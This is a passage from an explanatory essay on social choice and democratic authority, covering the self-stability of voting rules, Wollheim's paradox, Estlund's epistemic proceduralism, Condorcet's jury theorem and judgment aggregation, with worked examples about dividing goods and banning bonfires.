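Counting ballots that recorded strength of feeling would also be difficult because, as Baum observes, many people hold values they refuse to trade against anything else. One person may think it always wrong to pollute heavily, and another may think it always wrong to stop people driving as they like. If both views have unlimited strength, nobody can weigh one against the other, but capping their strength would misrepresent what both people believe.

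### Can a vote choose the method?

The nine people could vote on how to count their votes. But if they can see which option each method would select, the four who want option a will rank plurality voting first, the Borda count second and the runoff third. The others will also rank the methods by the options they would select. Their ballots on the methods will then have the same pattern as their ballots on the options, so plurality voting, the Borda count and the runoff would each select itself if used to count the new ballots.

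Each method thus selects itself, but this depends on the rankings in the example. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that if preferences can vary widely enough, only a dictatorial method always selects itself.

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) set a weaker requirement, that a group would not vote to replace the rule it has. In their model, a group decides whether to change the status quo, and a voting rule is the number of votes, s, that a change requires. If s is at least a majority and people already know whether they support the change, a vote on the rule will not alter it. If the supporters have enough votes to pass the change, their opponents are too few to raise s. Otherwise, the supporters are too few to lower it.

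People may have to choose a voting rule when they know only how likely they are to favour some future change. Barbera and Jackson call a rule that requires s votes for change self-stable if fewer than s people prefer any given alternative rule. When everybody is equally likely to want change and the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if each person has only a 1 per cent chance of wanting change, because whenever the group divides, each person is more likely to be on the larger side and so wants that side to win.

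When people differ in how likely they are to favour change, there may be no self-stable rule, meaning one that the group would not vote to replace under that same rule. In one example, three of five voters each have a probability of 1/2 of favouring change, and the other two have probabilities of 3/8 and 3/16. The first three would like a change to require two votes, the fourth would like it to require three, and the fifth four. If the rule requires four votes, the first four voters lower it to three, and the first three then lower it to two. Two votes are then enough to change the rule, so the last two voters raise it back to three. A rule requiring one vote or five would not last either, because everybody would want to change it.

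A constitution can prevent this by requiring a different number of votes to change the rule than to make ordinary decisions. Majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for amendments, is always self-stable, because in any group somebody would oppose raising the threshold and somebody would oppose lowering it. In California, by contrast, school bonds needed two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000 voters lowered it to 55 per cent. The change passed with 53.4 per cent in favour, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond even under the new rule.

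Self-stability explains which rules last but, as Barbera and Jackson say, it does not show which rules are good. A rule that only a unanimous vote can change could survive even if almost everyone had come to dislike it. Their model also takes the electorate as given, and each vote is between two options that somebody has already chosen.

People could vote on the properties they want a decision to have, instead of voting on methods. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) proposes a framework for such properties, or axioms, which can concern the votes, the method, the outcome or some combination. This allows for people whose views on procedure and substance are hard to separate. One of the paper's examples is a researcher who wants plurality voting to choose a conference's best paper but would accept any method that chose the researcher's own paper.

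In 2023 Schmidtlein and Endriss proposed that a group rank its axioms in order. The first axiom that leaves only one possible outcome for the votes cast decides the matter. But Abramowitz and Mattei show that the resulting method can violate one of the axioms. Suppose only two patterns of votes are possible. The first axiom allows two methods, one that always answers "yes" and one that answers "yes" to the first pattern and "no" to the second. Both answer "yes" to the first pattern, so the first axiom decides that case but leaves the other open. The second axiom allows only a method that answers "no" to the first pattern and "yes" to the second, so it decides the open case as "yes". The group therefore always answers "yes", which the second axiom forbids.

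Somebody must also decide which axiom comes first. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this regress in 1962 when discussing how to choose a rule for making constitutions, asking, "How is the rule itself chosen?" They turned to unanimous consent, which is attractive because nobody loses the vote. But A, B and C can unanimously agree to exclude the four newcomers. And if all seven must agree, anyone who benefits from the present arrangement can keep it by refusing.

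### Riker and his critics

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker argued from findings like these that it is a mistake to read an election result as the will of the people. Different methods can select different winners from the same ballots, whoever sets the agenda can exploit cycles, and voters can misreport their preferences. Riker valued elections only because they allow citizens to remove officials.

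Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied in 1986 that this argument does not refute people who see a vote as fallible evidence of what is good for the group, because they can accept that the evidence is sometimes unclear. Coleman and Ferejohn also thought that Riker's own defence of elections required more than he allowed, since elections discipline officials only if bad officials are more likely to lose than good ones.

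Mackie (2006) argues in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory* that treating votes as evidence would not be enough to refute Riker, even if it were correct. This seems right, because if voting results really were arbitrary, they would be poor evidence of anything. Mackie instead denies that voting is as unstable as Riker thought.

Much of the disagreement is about how often cycles occur. If each of three voters is equally likely to have any of the six strict rankings of three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or one in 18. On the same assumption, cycles become more likely as voters are added. But Mackie points out that no other assumption makes cycles so likely, and that any departure from it makes them rarer as the electorate grows. Real people's rankings tend to overlap, partly because nearly everyone wants things like peace and prosperity.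 Mackie cites measurements of real voters' preferences where cycles are absent or trivial and the common voting methods tend to agree.

He is nearly as confident about legislatures, where he says researchers have not demonstrated the cycles Riker described. In laboratory experiments, researchers assigned participants favourite points and paid them more the closer the majority's decision came to those points. Most decisions were near the centre, and 93 per cent fell within the set of options that no other option covers.

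This is a good answer to the charge that voting results are meaningless, at least in large electorates. But it does not help the Mexicans in Arrhenius's referendum, where there are only two options, so no cycle is possible, and what the American majority wants is clear.

The answer is also weaker for disputes that are only about how to divide something, like the one between A, B and C. Mackie accepts that the set of uncovered options is large in such cases, which suggests instability. But he notes that some legislatures settle these disputes stably by giving nearly everyone a share. One explanation he offers is that the legislators care about fairness.

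## Does winning a vote make a rule binding, or show that it is right?

A and C have outvoted B, so the group will keep its present holdings instead of dividing the 100 units by hours worked. B still thinks hours are the fairer basis. But B is also a democrat, and believes the group ought to do what the majority decides. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim pointed out in 1962 that people in this position seem to contradict themselves:

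1. The group ought to divide the units by hours worked.
2. The group ought to adopt whichever rule the majority chooses.
3. The majority chose present holdings.
4. So the group ought to keep present holdings.

B accepts the first three statements, and the second and third imply the fourth. But the group can't follow both rules.

B could escape Wollheim's paradox by giving up the first statement and saying, "I only ever wanted division by hours if most people agreed." González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, objects that this works only if few people do it. He imagines Mary, who distrusts her own taste and always votes for the dish she expects her friends to choose. If all her friends vote by the same method, each is waiting to learn what the others want, and nothing determines which dish wins.

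B could instead give up the second statement and go along with present holdings only because resistance would have bad consequences. The philosopher Richard Arneson accepts the implication that anyone with the power to implement the correct policy should do so even if others disagree. This position is consistent but undemocratic. It also seems to misdescribe most people. González-Ricoy cites a review by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people decide how far to defer to authorities mainly by judging whether their procedures are fair, though this doesn't prove that anyone has a duty to defer.

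A third solution keeps both beliefs. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (1967) argues that the outvoted democrat is answering two different questions. In Waldron's version, B answers "divide by hours" when the question is which rule is just, and "keep present holdings" when the question is what the group should do given that it disagrees about justice. González-Ricoy gives the example of a demonstrator in Cairo in 2013, after the army had deposed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. The demonstrator insisted that the protests were about the polls and democracy, not about Morsi or Islam. Someone who disliked all of Morsi's policies could have joined the protests for the same reason.

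This removes the contradiction, but it would work equally well if B believed the group should follow the Pope, a panel of experts or a lottery. B still needs a reason to let the majority answer the second question.

### Reasons that do not depend on content

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that commands are meant to give people what he called content-independent reasons, which come from how a rule was made and not from what it says. Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* gives the example of a parent who tells a child to go to bed and, when the child asks why, answers, "Because I told you to." This gives the child a reason that has nothing to do with the benefits of sleep. If the parent had said "Eat your peas" instead, the child would have had an equally strong reason to eat them. The child would have had no such reason to go to bed if a stranger had given the order.

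On Adams's definition, the content of a command determines what we have a reason to do, but not whether we have a reason or how strong it is. If majority decisions bind people in this way, B's duty to accept present holdings is as strong as A's duty would have been to accept division by hours if that had won.

Content-independence resembles neutrality, but it concerns why people should obey the result of a vote, whereas neutrality concerns how the method picks that result. A jury that needs more votes to convict than to acquit isn't neutral, yet its verdict can still bind people who think it is wrong.

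Very unjust laws are a problem for this account. If A and C voted to enslave B, B would have no duty to submit, and the reason is plainly what they voted for. One answer is that every authority has a limited range, and its rules bind regardless of content only within that range. A parent can set a bedtime but can't oblige a child to rob a shop. To find the limits of a majority's authority, we need to know where that authority comes from.

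### An equal say

Waldron starts from the fact that people disagree about justice but still need a common rule. He writes that the law makes demands on people who think there are good grounds for believing the legislature is mistaken. These people need a justification that doesn't depend on liking the result. Majority voting offers them one, because it gives their opinions the same weight as everyone else's.

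Waldron (2006) uses this argument against letting judges overrule legislatures. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* assumes a society with democratic institutions, courts and a commitment to rights, whose members disagree about what those rights are. In a passage quoted in *In Defense of Judicial Review*, Waldron finds the reasons about outcomes "at best inconclusive" and the reasons about process "quite one-sided" in favour of legislatures. *In Defense of Judicial Review* replies that a gain in the quality of decisions might still outweigh a loss in procedural legitimacy. Waldron's conclusion seems to depend on the outcomes being hard to compare. If courts clearly protected people like C better than legislatures did, there would be a strong reason to weigh against the argument from equal votes.

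The American philosopher Thomas Christiano relies on equality more directly. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he argues that justice requires people to treat one another publicly as equals, and that a democratic assembly does this by giving each person an equal say. If B ignores the vote, B puts their own judgement above A's and C's. Christiano compares this to "treating myself like a god or the others like children". The philosopher Jason Brennan quotes this passage to criticise it in *Judgments of Superiority* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016), an excerpt from his book *Against Democracy*.

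The comparison with children is too strong. Anyone who disagrees with others thinks their own judgement is better on that point, and B can think A and C are wrong about hours without regarding them as children. Christiano's argument is more plausible as a claim about how B acts. B may think A and C are wrong and say so at every meeting, but taking the units by force would deny them the say in the decision that B had.

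Christiano also thinks public equality limits what majorities can do, because it supports liberal rights and an economic minimum. Ten explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that, on this view, citizens must obey a decision that is merely mistaken about justice, but not one that violates public equality. If A and B cancelled C's vote, they would destroy the equality that gave their decisions authority. In *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, Brettschneider thinks even such a law would keep some authority, but a weightier duty to uphold democratic values would override it.

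The regressive transfer is harder to classify because it leaves C with 15 units, and whether C must accept that depends on whether 15 is below the economic minimum. So Christiano can say that C must obey a majority that is wrong about who deserves what, but only after someone has settled how much C needs.

Equal votes can also produce opposite results. Miller's five voters approved three proposals when they voted on each separately, but rejected all three as a package. *Political Equality* (Christiano 1990) concludes from a similar case that we cannot work out what political equality is from the voting procedure alone. So when B loses a fair vote, B can be sure of having had an equal vote, but not that every equally fair way of voting would have given the same result.

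Viehoff argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that even if democracy is the only way to treat people as equals, and people have a duty to obey democratic decisions, the first fact may not explain the second. A follower of Hobbes could accept both and still think that the duty comes entirely from the need for order.

González-Ricoy therefore looks for reasons that do not rest on disagreement alone. He notes that disagreement varies from place to place (language policy divides Belgium far more than France), and that people also disagree about procedures, which leads back to the regress that Buchanan and Tullock described. He argues instead that citizens have a right to shape their life together, even if they do it badly. Someone who was certain what a just tax system would be, and could impose it, could still defer to the voters to avoid ruling them for their own good. He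 admits that this reason is overridden when the wrong is serious enough or falls on people who had no input.

It is a good reason not to save a group from its own mistakes. It is less persuasive when A and B take 10 units from C, because their mistake harms C. González-Ricoy extends the right to decisions that wrong some members of the group, but C could reasonably ask why A and B should shape their collective identity at C's expense.

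### Why not toss a coin?

The American philosopher David Estlund thinks all purely egalitarian defences of voting leave something out. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) asks us to imagine replacing the vote in an election with a coin toss and keeping everything else the same. The coin toss would be much cheaper and also fair, at least if fairness means that everyone has an equal chance of changing the outcome, since everyone's chance would be zero. Yet hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss. Estlund infers that we want a procedure to take account of people's views because we expect those views to be reasonably intelligent, or at least better than chance.

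Defenders of equality can reply that a coin toss treats voters alike and options alike but lacks May's third property, responsiveness to votes. If the toss selected division by hours, B would prevail over both A and C. Rosebury argues in *The Moral Weight of a Democratic Majority* that a majority has some moral weight because everyone has equal moral standing, including the people who happen to be in the majority. Someone can accept this without thinking that A and C are likely to be right.

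How well the reply works depends on what the votes record. When Mulligan's friends choose a restaurant, counting their wishes makes sense even though nobody's wish is correct. But Estlund's challenge is strongest when the ballots record opinions about justice, because it would be strange to give those opinions so much weight while believing that they had no tendency to be true.

Estlund argues that knowing the right answer does not entitle experts to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, that would not entitle anyone to force atheists to obey Catholic doctrine. Estlund thinks a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and a view can be qualified without being true. He disqualifies some views,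 such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others.

The resulting theory, epistemic proceduralism, holds that democratic decisions have authority because they come from a procedure that tends to produce good decisions and that all qualified points of view can accept. B can therefore have a duty to follow a decision that is wrong. Unlike a purely procedural theory, epistemic proceduralism would fail if voting were no better than chance, and it needs a substantive judgement about whose objections count.

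### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet argued that voting can do much better than chance. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing it. With three voters, the majority is correct if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). When p is 0.6, the majority is correct with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. When p is 0.4, that probability is only 0.352.

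| Number of voters | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 10,001 | Almost 1 | 0.98 | Almost 0 |

We can see why by adding two voters to a group with an odd number. They change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and both of them join the other side. This corrects a mistake if both are right and creates one if both are wrong. Correcting a mistake is more likely than creating one exactly when p is above one half. So each extra pair makes the group more reliable if p is above one half and less reliable if it is below. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

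These probabilities describe the method before anyone votes. Once B knows the result, the size of the majority matters too. If both options seemed equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds that the winner is correct are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin. With p at 0.6, the winner of a three-to-nothing vote is correct with probability 0.77. A two-to-one vote has a margin of one, so the probability is 0.6, the same as if one person had voted. So B's defeat is rather weak evidence that present holdings are just, even if all of Condorcet's assumptions hold.

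In a large electorate the same formula gives results that are hard to believe. If a million people who are each right with probability 0.51 split 51 to 49 per cent, the margin is 20,000 votes, and by the formula the majority is almost certainly correct. The 490,000 people who lost should conclude that they were mistaken. Few of them would, and they might sensibly doubt that the formula's assumptions apply to them.

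One reason for doubt is that votes may not be independent. If C simply copies A, the majority is right exactly when A is right, so its reliability stays at 0.6. Voters can also go wrong together without copying each other. If everyone relies on the same false record of hours worked, adding a thousand voters who consult it will not help. Mulligan notes that theorists have extended the model to votes that are not independent, but we then need to know how the votes depend on one another.

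Competence is a more serious problem for moral questions. Voters can do worse than a coin toss, because a prejudice can make them wrong consistently. If most of an electorate shares the prejudice, adding more voters like them makes a wrong decision more likely. Estlund doubts that we can take better-than-chance voters for granted, and calls one of his chapters "The Irrelevance of the Jury Theorem". His argument requires voting to do better than a coin toss, but he does not rely on Condorcet's theorem to show that it does.

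### What a correct answer would be

The theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. If "correct" just meant "chosen by the majority", the majority would be correct with probability 1, and the theorem would have nothing to calculate. If it meant "good for most of the voters", the regressive transfer would be correct, and A and B would be excellent judges of it, since each can see that they gain. But C objects that the transfer is unjust, and neither definition is about justice.

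Estlund uses a minimal notion of moral truth. If gender discrimination is unjust, he says, then it is true that it is unjust. Most people can accept this, and it is enough for the theorem to make sense. But A, B and C still can't estimate p, because they have no record of whose sense of justice is reliable.

### Democratic discussion as evidence

The Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Nino tried to explain both what moral truth is and why voters might find it. *The Epistemological Moral Relevance of Democracy* (Nino, 1991) begins with a campaigner against divorce in Argentina who told a television interviewer that he wanted a plebiscite but saw no reason to respect the result if he lost, because divorce was contrary to the moral law. Nino thought this raised a general problem. A moral person does not need a law that requires what morality already requires, and has no reason to follow one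 that requires something wrong.

Nino's solution depends on how we come to know what morality requires. He considers a moral principle valid if everyone it affects would accept it under ideal conditions, in which they were fully impartial, rational and informed. Real discussion doesn't create valid principles, because there must already be something for the participants to argue about. Nino also rejects the idea that majority belief makes a principle right, since dissenters would then be wrong by definition and moral progress would be impossible. But real discussion can approximate ideal conditions. People usually know their own interests best, so someone who thinks alone, or only with similar people, is likely to overlook other people's interests. If everyone affected takes part and eventually agrees, their agreement is good evidence of what they would have accepted under ideal conditions.

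Groups usually run out of time before they reach unanimity. Nino thinks they should then take a majority vote, because it is the closest available substitute. Requiring a larger majority would let a minority keep the status quo. He also argues that competition for votes pushes people towards impartiality. If a coalition neglects a minority, that minority becomes easy to recruit, so rival coalitions have a reason to offer it something better.

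But this part of the argument does not work well for the 100 units. In the majority cycle, C escaped the regressive transfer only by joining B to take everything from A. Here, competition for votes protects whoever was left out last time by leaving out someone else.

Nino also cites Condorcet and later theorists for the claim that a majority is more likely to be correct than its most competent member. Mulligan's doctors are a counterexample, since the specialist alone was slightly more reliable than the majority. Condorcet's theorem is also in some tension with Nino's emphasis on discussion. Discussion can make each person more likely to be right by exposing bad arguments, but it can also spread one persuasive mistake to everybody.

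He is more careful about individual votes. He thinks a majority of 70 per cent is probably more impartial than the minority it defeats, but does not say this of a majority of 51 per cent. He still thinks people should obey a narrow majority, because larger ones would never form if narrow ones did not count.

Nino says that B should comply even if B is sure that the majority is wrong. Otherwise B would be treating private reflection as the final authority, after accepting that democratic discussion is generally more reliable. In Mulligan's example, Sally refuses to impose her policy on abortion for the same reason. This reasoning has force against someone who overrides the vote whenever they feel confident, but less when B can point to a specific failure, such as a debate in which nobody mentioned C's illness. Similarly, a thermometer may be more reliable than my sense of temperature, but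 I would not trust it if I saw that it had been left on a radiator.

Nino allows for much of this. He accepts that any result can be revised if people show that ideal discussion would have ended differently, and he treats the rights that discussion requires, such as free expression, as fixed before the vote. He also concedes that actual democracies are far from the ideal, so the presumption in favour of their decisions tends to be slight. His argument therefore gives B a reason to reconsider but a rather weak reason to obey.

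### Aggregation inside ethics

Nino suggests in passing that impartial, rational and fully informed people would probably be bound to agree. Without this assumption, there may be no ideal consensus for real voters to approximate. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016), the legal scholar Matthew Adler uses Arrow's methods to examine this problem for theories on which moral facts consist in what certain idealised advisors would prefer. If the facts depend on several advisors who rank things differently, an account of what moral truth is must include a way to combine their rankings, even if nobody holds an election.

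Several well-known theories have this structure, though they allow for disagreement in different ways. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if *any* ideal observer would approve of it. His ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Michael Smith holds that claims about reasons are true only if the desires of fully rational people converge. Richard Brandt suggested that an act is wrong if it is prohibited by every moral code that all fully rational people would support for their society. He added that if such people did not all support the same code, "morally wrong" would need a slightly different definition.

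Adler gives each advisor a moral ranking of the options and looks for a function that turns any list of these rankings into a single ranking by moral goodness. He imposes several conditions, including versions of the Pareto principle, independence and equal treatment of the advisors. Unlike Arrow, he allows both the advisors' rankings and the final one to be incomplete, so one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another.

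If idealisation makes all the advisors agree, the moral ranking is the one they share. Adler shows that if they could instead have any rankings at all, and there are more than two options, only one function satisfies his main conditions. He calls it the Unanimity Rule because it ranks options only as far as the advisors agree. If the possible disagreements are more limited, other functions, such as majority voting, can satisfy the same conditions. But when Adler adds two further conditions, one of which requires consistency between different situations, the Unanimity Rule is again the only possibility.

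Arrow's conditions led to a dictator because he required a complete ranking. Adler avoids this result by allowing morality to leave some options unranked. Suppose that A, B and C, after becoming perfectly informed and impartial, still disagree about whether possession, work or need matters most. Each ranks the three division rules differently, and they don't all agree on the order of any two. Under the Unanimity Rule, none of the three rules is morally better than another. A plan to burn half the units and divide the rest could still be worse than all three rules, if A, B and C all thought so.

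A philosopher could close the gaps by describing the advisors more fully, for instance by stipulating that an impartial person gives priority to the worst off. The advisors might then agree on division by household, but only because the stipulation already favoured it. If we leave the gaps open, none of the three rules is the correct answer, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply to the choice among them. A, B and C could still vote to pick one, and B could still have a duty to accept the result, but B would have no reason to treat the majority's vote as evidence about which rule was best.

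## What happens when a group votes on principles instead of outcomes?

When A and C outvoted B, the tally recorded which rule each favoured but not why. A group that wants its rules to rest on reasons could vote on the reasons, adopt the principles that win, and work out what those principles require.

Suppose A, B and C are deciding whether to ban garden bonfires. They consider three statements:

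- p: bonfires harm the neighbours.
- q: harm of this kind justifies a ban.
- r: the group should ban bonfires.

All of them agree that r is true exactly when p and q are both true. They answer as follows:

| | p (harm) | q (harm justifies a ban) | r (ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. B thinks the smoke is harmful but that neighbours should put up with it. C thinks harmful smoke would justify a ban but that this smoke is harmless. Yet most members accept that bonfires do harm, most accept that such harm justifies a ban, and most reject the ban. The group therefore bans bonfires if it votes on p and q and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes on r.

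This is a problem of judgment aggregation, which means combining people's yes-or-no judgements on logically connected statements.

### From courtrooms to other groups

The modern discussion began with courts. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), Kornhauser and Sager, two American law professors, imagined a man appealing his conviction on two grounds, that he had confessed under coercion and that the jury selection was discriminatory. One of three judges accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. If the judges vote on each ground separately, both grounds fail by two to one and the man stays in prison. But two of the three judges think his trial was unfair and would each have reversed the conviction if sitting alone.

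Kornhauser and Sager found this result unfair, because a disagreement about what went wrong at a trial may not be enough reason to keep someone in prison. They also saw a benefit in voting on each ground. It helps a court develop a clear account of, for example, what makes a confession coerced, so similar cases are more likely to end the same way.

The problem became known as the doctrinal paradox. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) gives a standard example, in which a court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges' answers follow the same pattern as the answers about bonfires. Pettit later pointed out that the problem does not depend on legal doctrine, and called it the discursive dilemma.

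A vote on principles can support an outcome that every voter opposes, which is more extreme than the bonfire case. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three workers who own their company and are thinking of giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can afford the loss. Each worker accepts two of these statements and rejects a different one. Every statement therefore wins two to one, although all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

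### List and Pettit's theorem

A group might hope to avoid such results by replacing majority voting with a better method. List and Pettit proved that no method can satisfy all of the following conditions when a group of two or more people judges p, q, "p and q", and the negations of these statements:

- Universal domain: the method gives a result for every combination of individual judgements, provided that each person's own judgements are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them.
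- Anonymity: exchanging judgements between people does not change the result.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and it does so in the same way for every statement.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts either each statement or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts everything that follows from what it accepts.

The bonfire table proves this for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of people who accept a statement can matter. Two people accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not r", so the group must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because p and q imply r. If it accepts none, it must accept "not p", "not q" and r, which is also a contradiction, because r implies p.

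We extend the proof to larger groups with an odd number of people by adding people in pairs, one who accepts p, q and r and one who rejects all three. In a group with an even number of people, exactly half may accept r, in which case the group must accept both r and its negation, or neither.

Systematicity combines independence with neutrality, applied to statements instead of options. A systematic method must treat "bonfires harm the neighbours" and "ban bonfires" the same way, although the first is a claim about harm and the second is a proposal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows from a later theorem of the same kind. Condorcet's majority cycle also fits the pattern if we read a ranking as a set of judgements such as "x is better than y".

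Majority voting on separate statements can produce a contradiction only if the list contains a set of three or more statements that cannot all be true together, but would be compatible if we removed any one of them. In the bonfire case, p, q and "not r" form such a set.

### Voting only on the premises

The group could vote on the premises, p and q, and infer its answer on r. This premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, since it ignores members' views on r. The result is always consistent, and the group can explain its rule. But the group adopts a ban that two of its three members oppose, and the workers would make a sacrifice that all of them oppose.

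The procedure also rewards lying. B could prevent the ban by voting that bonfires are harmless, and C could prevent it by voting that harm does not justify a ban. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that methods that violate independence are generally vulnerable to strategic voting.

If p and q both have correct answers, we can ask which procedure is more likely to reach the right decision. Suppose each of the three people has a 60 per cent chance of being right about each statement, and all their errors are independent. The chances that the group makes the right decision about the ban are then:

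| | Vote on p and q | Vote on r |
|---|---|---|
| p and q are both true | 42% | 30% |
| Only one of them is true | 77% | 85% |
| Neither is true | 88% | 93% |

Voting on r makes a ban harder to pass, which helps only when the ban would be wrong. In a large electorate, voting on the premises works much better, because Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority is almost certain to be right about each one. A large electorate voting on r would almost certainly reject a justified ban, because each voter has only a 36 per cent chance of accepting both premises when both are true. This is a good argument for voting on premises if q has a correct answer that voters tend to find. It is much weaker if even fully informed and impartial people would disagree about how much smoke neighbours should tolerate.

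Someone has to decide which propositions are the premises before a group can vote on them. List and Pettit say that premises carry "no independent mark of priority". For example, someone may be surer that people should be free to light bonfires than of any principle about harm. They could reason that bonfires do harm, that people may light them anyway, and therefore that harm of this kind does not justify a ban. Here the answer on whether to ban bonfires (r) is a premise, and the answer on whether such harm justifies a ban (q) is the conclusion.

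The result also depends on how finely the group divides the question. If the judges in the criminal appeal vote separately on the confession and the jury, the conviction stands. If they vote on whether the trial was fair, two of them say no and the conviction is overturned. To choose between these questions, they need a view about what a court owes a defendant when most judges find the trial unfair but disagree about why.

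### Voting only on the conclusion

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes on the conclusion, r, and takes no position on the premises, p and q. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List associates this procedure with a "minimal liberal" account of collective decisions, in which people agree on what to do and keep their reasons private.

List gives the example of legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat but disagree about why. Some value its beauty, others its religious significance or the tourists it attracts. An atheist might vote to protect the habitat but object to a law that described it as God's creation. If three legislators each accept a different one of these reasons and vote on each reason separately, every reason fails by two to one. The premise-based procedure then leaves the habitat unprotected, although everyone wants to protect it.

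Keeping reasons private makes it harder for a group to decide similar cases. B and C opposed the bonfire ban for incompatible reasons, so that vote gives little guidance if someone proposes a ban on smoky barbecues. The group also cannot give A a shared reason for its decision on bonfires. On the rival "comprehensive deliberative" account, a group should decide its reasons publicly and keep them coherent from one decision to the next. The choice between voting on premises and voting on conclusions therefore depends partly on whether people are entitled to a common justification for the rules they live under.

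Kornhauser and Sager thought neither procedure was always better, but objected to cases being decided by "an unconsidered choice of voting protocol". They proposed that judges hold a "metavote" on the procedure after discussing, for example, whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more and how serious the consequences are. This at least makes the judges discuss the choice openly. But judges who can predict the outcomes may vote for the procedure that favours their side, like the nine people choosing between plurality voting, a runoff and the Borda count.

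### Fixing an order of questions

The group could instead consider the statements one at a time and treat each answer as binding. Once an answer follows from earlier ones, the group adopts it whatever the majority thinks. The result then depends on the order:

| Order | What the majority decides | What the group must then accept |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | Bonfires do harm, and such harm justifies a ban | Ban bonfires |
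| p, r, q | Bonfires do harm, and there should be no ban | Such harm does not justify a ban |
| q, r, p | Such harm justifies a ban, and there should be no ban | Bonfires do no harm |

The last order is especially odd because the group infers from its decision to permit bonfires that the smoke is not harmful, although two of its three members believe it is. Whoever sets the order can choose between these results, much as an agenda-setter can exploit a majority cycle.

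Often nobody chooses the order of the votes. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September, it must decide whether to cut other spending. Most members may oppose those cuts, but unless the party is willing to borrow, it must accept them or reverse an earlier decision. If the September question had come up first, the party might have protected other spending and given up the tax cut or the extra money for defence.

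Distance-based methods choose the consistent set of answers closest to people's own, without requiring premises or an order. If we count one point for each answer on which a person differs from the group, A's, B's and C's sets of answers each score four and tie for closest, while rejecting all three statements scores five. If a disagreement about r counts double, A's set scores six while B's and C's each score five, so the ban fails. The group must therefore still decide how much each statement matters.

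### Requiring more than a majority

If a group accepts a statement only when more than two thirds of its members do, it cannot accept p, q and "not r" together. If it did, fewer than one third of its members would reject each statement, so at least one person would have to accept all three and would be inconsistent. More generally, if the largest set of statements that conflict only when taken together contains k statements, the group needs a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k to avoid this. If k is ten, that is more than 90 per cent.

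A, B and C would have to be unanimous to pass the two-thirds threshold, so they would accept none of the three statements and none of their negations. People would go on lighting bonfires as if the ban had lost. A high threshold therefore favours whatever is already happening, even though the group has not judged it to be right.

Larger groups can also accept premises without accepting what follows from them. Suppose 70 out of 100 people accept p, 70 accept q, and 40 accept both. The group accepts p and q but takes no position on the ban, which only 40 members support. If it commits to everything that follows from its judgements, it must ban bonfires against the wishes of 60 members. Its judgements are then consistent, but it has again given up systematicity.

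### A code adopted clause by clause

Suppose A, B and C run a small library and vote separately on three rules: opening every evening, having two people on duty at all times, and spending no more than last year. The library can follow any two of these rules but not all three. A opposes only the spending limit, B only the two-person requirement, and C only evening opening, so each of them supports a set of rules the library could follow. But every rule passes by two to one, so the group adopts a set that it can't follow.

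They may not notice this until the money runs out. The staff will then have to break one of the clauses, and may break a different one each month.

A set of rules can also be consistent without making much sense as a whole. Kornhauser and Sager imagine three judges with different theories of free speech reviewing three laws. The first judge would uphold a ban on misleading advertisements and a ban on leaflets in public places, but strike down a ban on corporate campaigning in referendums. The second would strike down all three laws, and the third only the ban on leaflets. The majority upholds the advertising ban and strikes down the other two, which none of the judges would have done alone. The court is consistent, because it would decide the same cases the same way again. But its decisions may not follow from any unified set of principles, so citizens would find it hard to predict how it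 would rule on a fourth law.

Other clauses conflict only in particular circumstances. Kornhauser and Sager point out that a landlord can make one binding agreement to do something and another not to do it, even though the rules that make agreements binding don't contradict each other. A hospital's code might require staff to keep patients' secrets and to warn people who are in danger. These clauses conflict when a patient with a dangerous infection refuses to tell a partner. Even a unanimous vote for both clauses wouldn't show which one staff should follow.

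The staff could vote on how to rank the clauses, but with three or more clauses the majority's ranking may form a cycle. Even a clear ranking might be too crude if most people want a warning to come first when the danger is grave and secrecy when it is slight. Somebody would then have to decide how grave the danger must be. The same problem could arise with an AI constitution, a written set of principles used to train an AI model's behaviour, if people approved its clauses one at a time.

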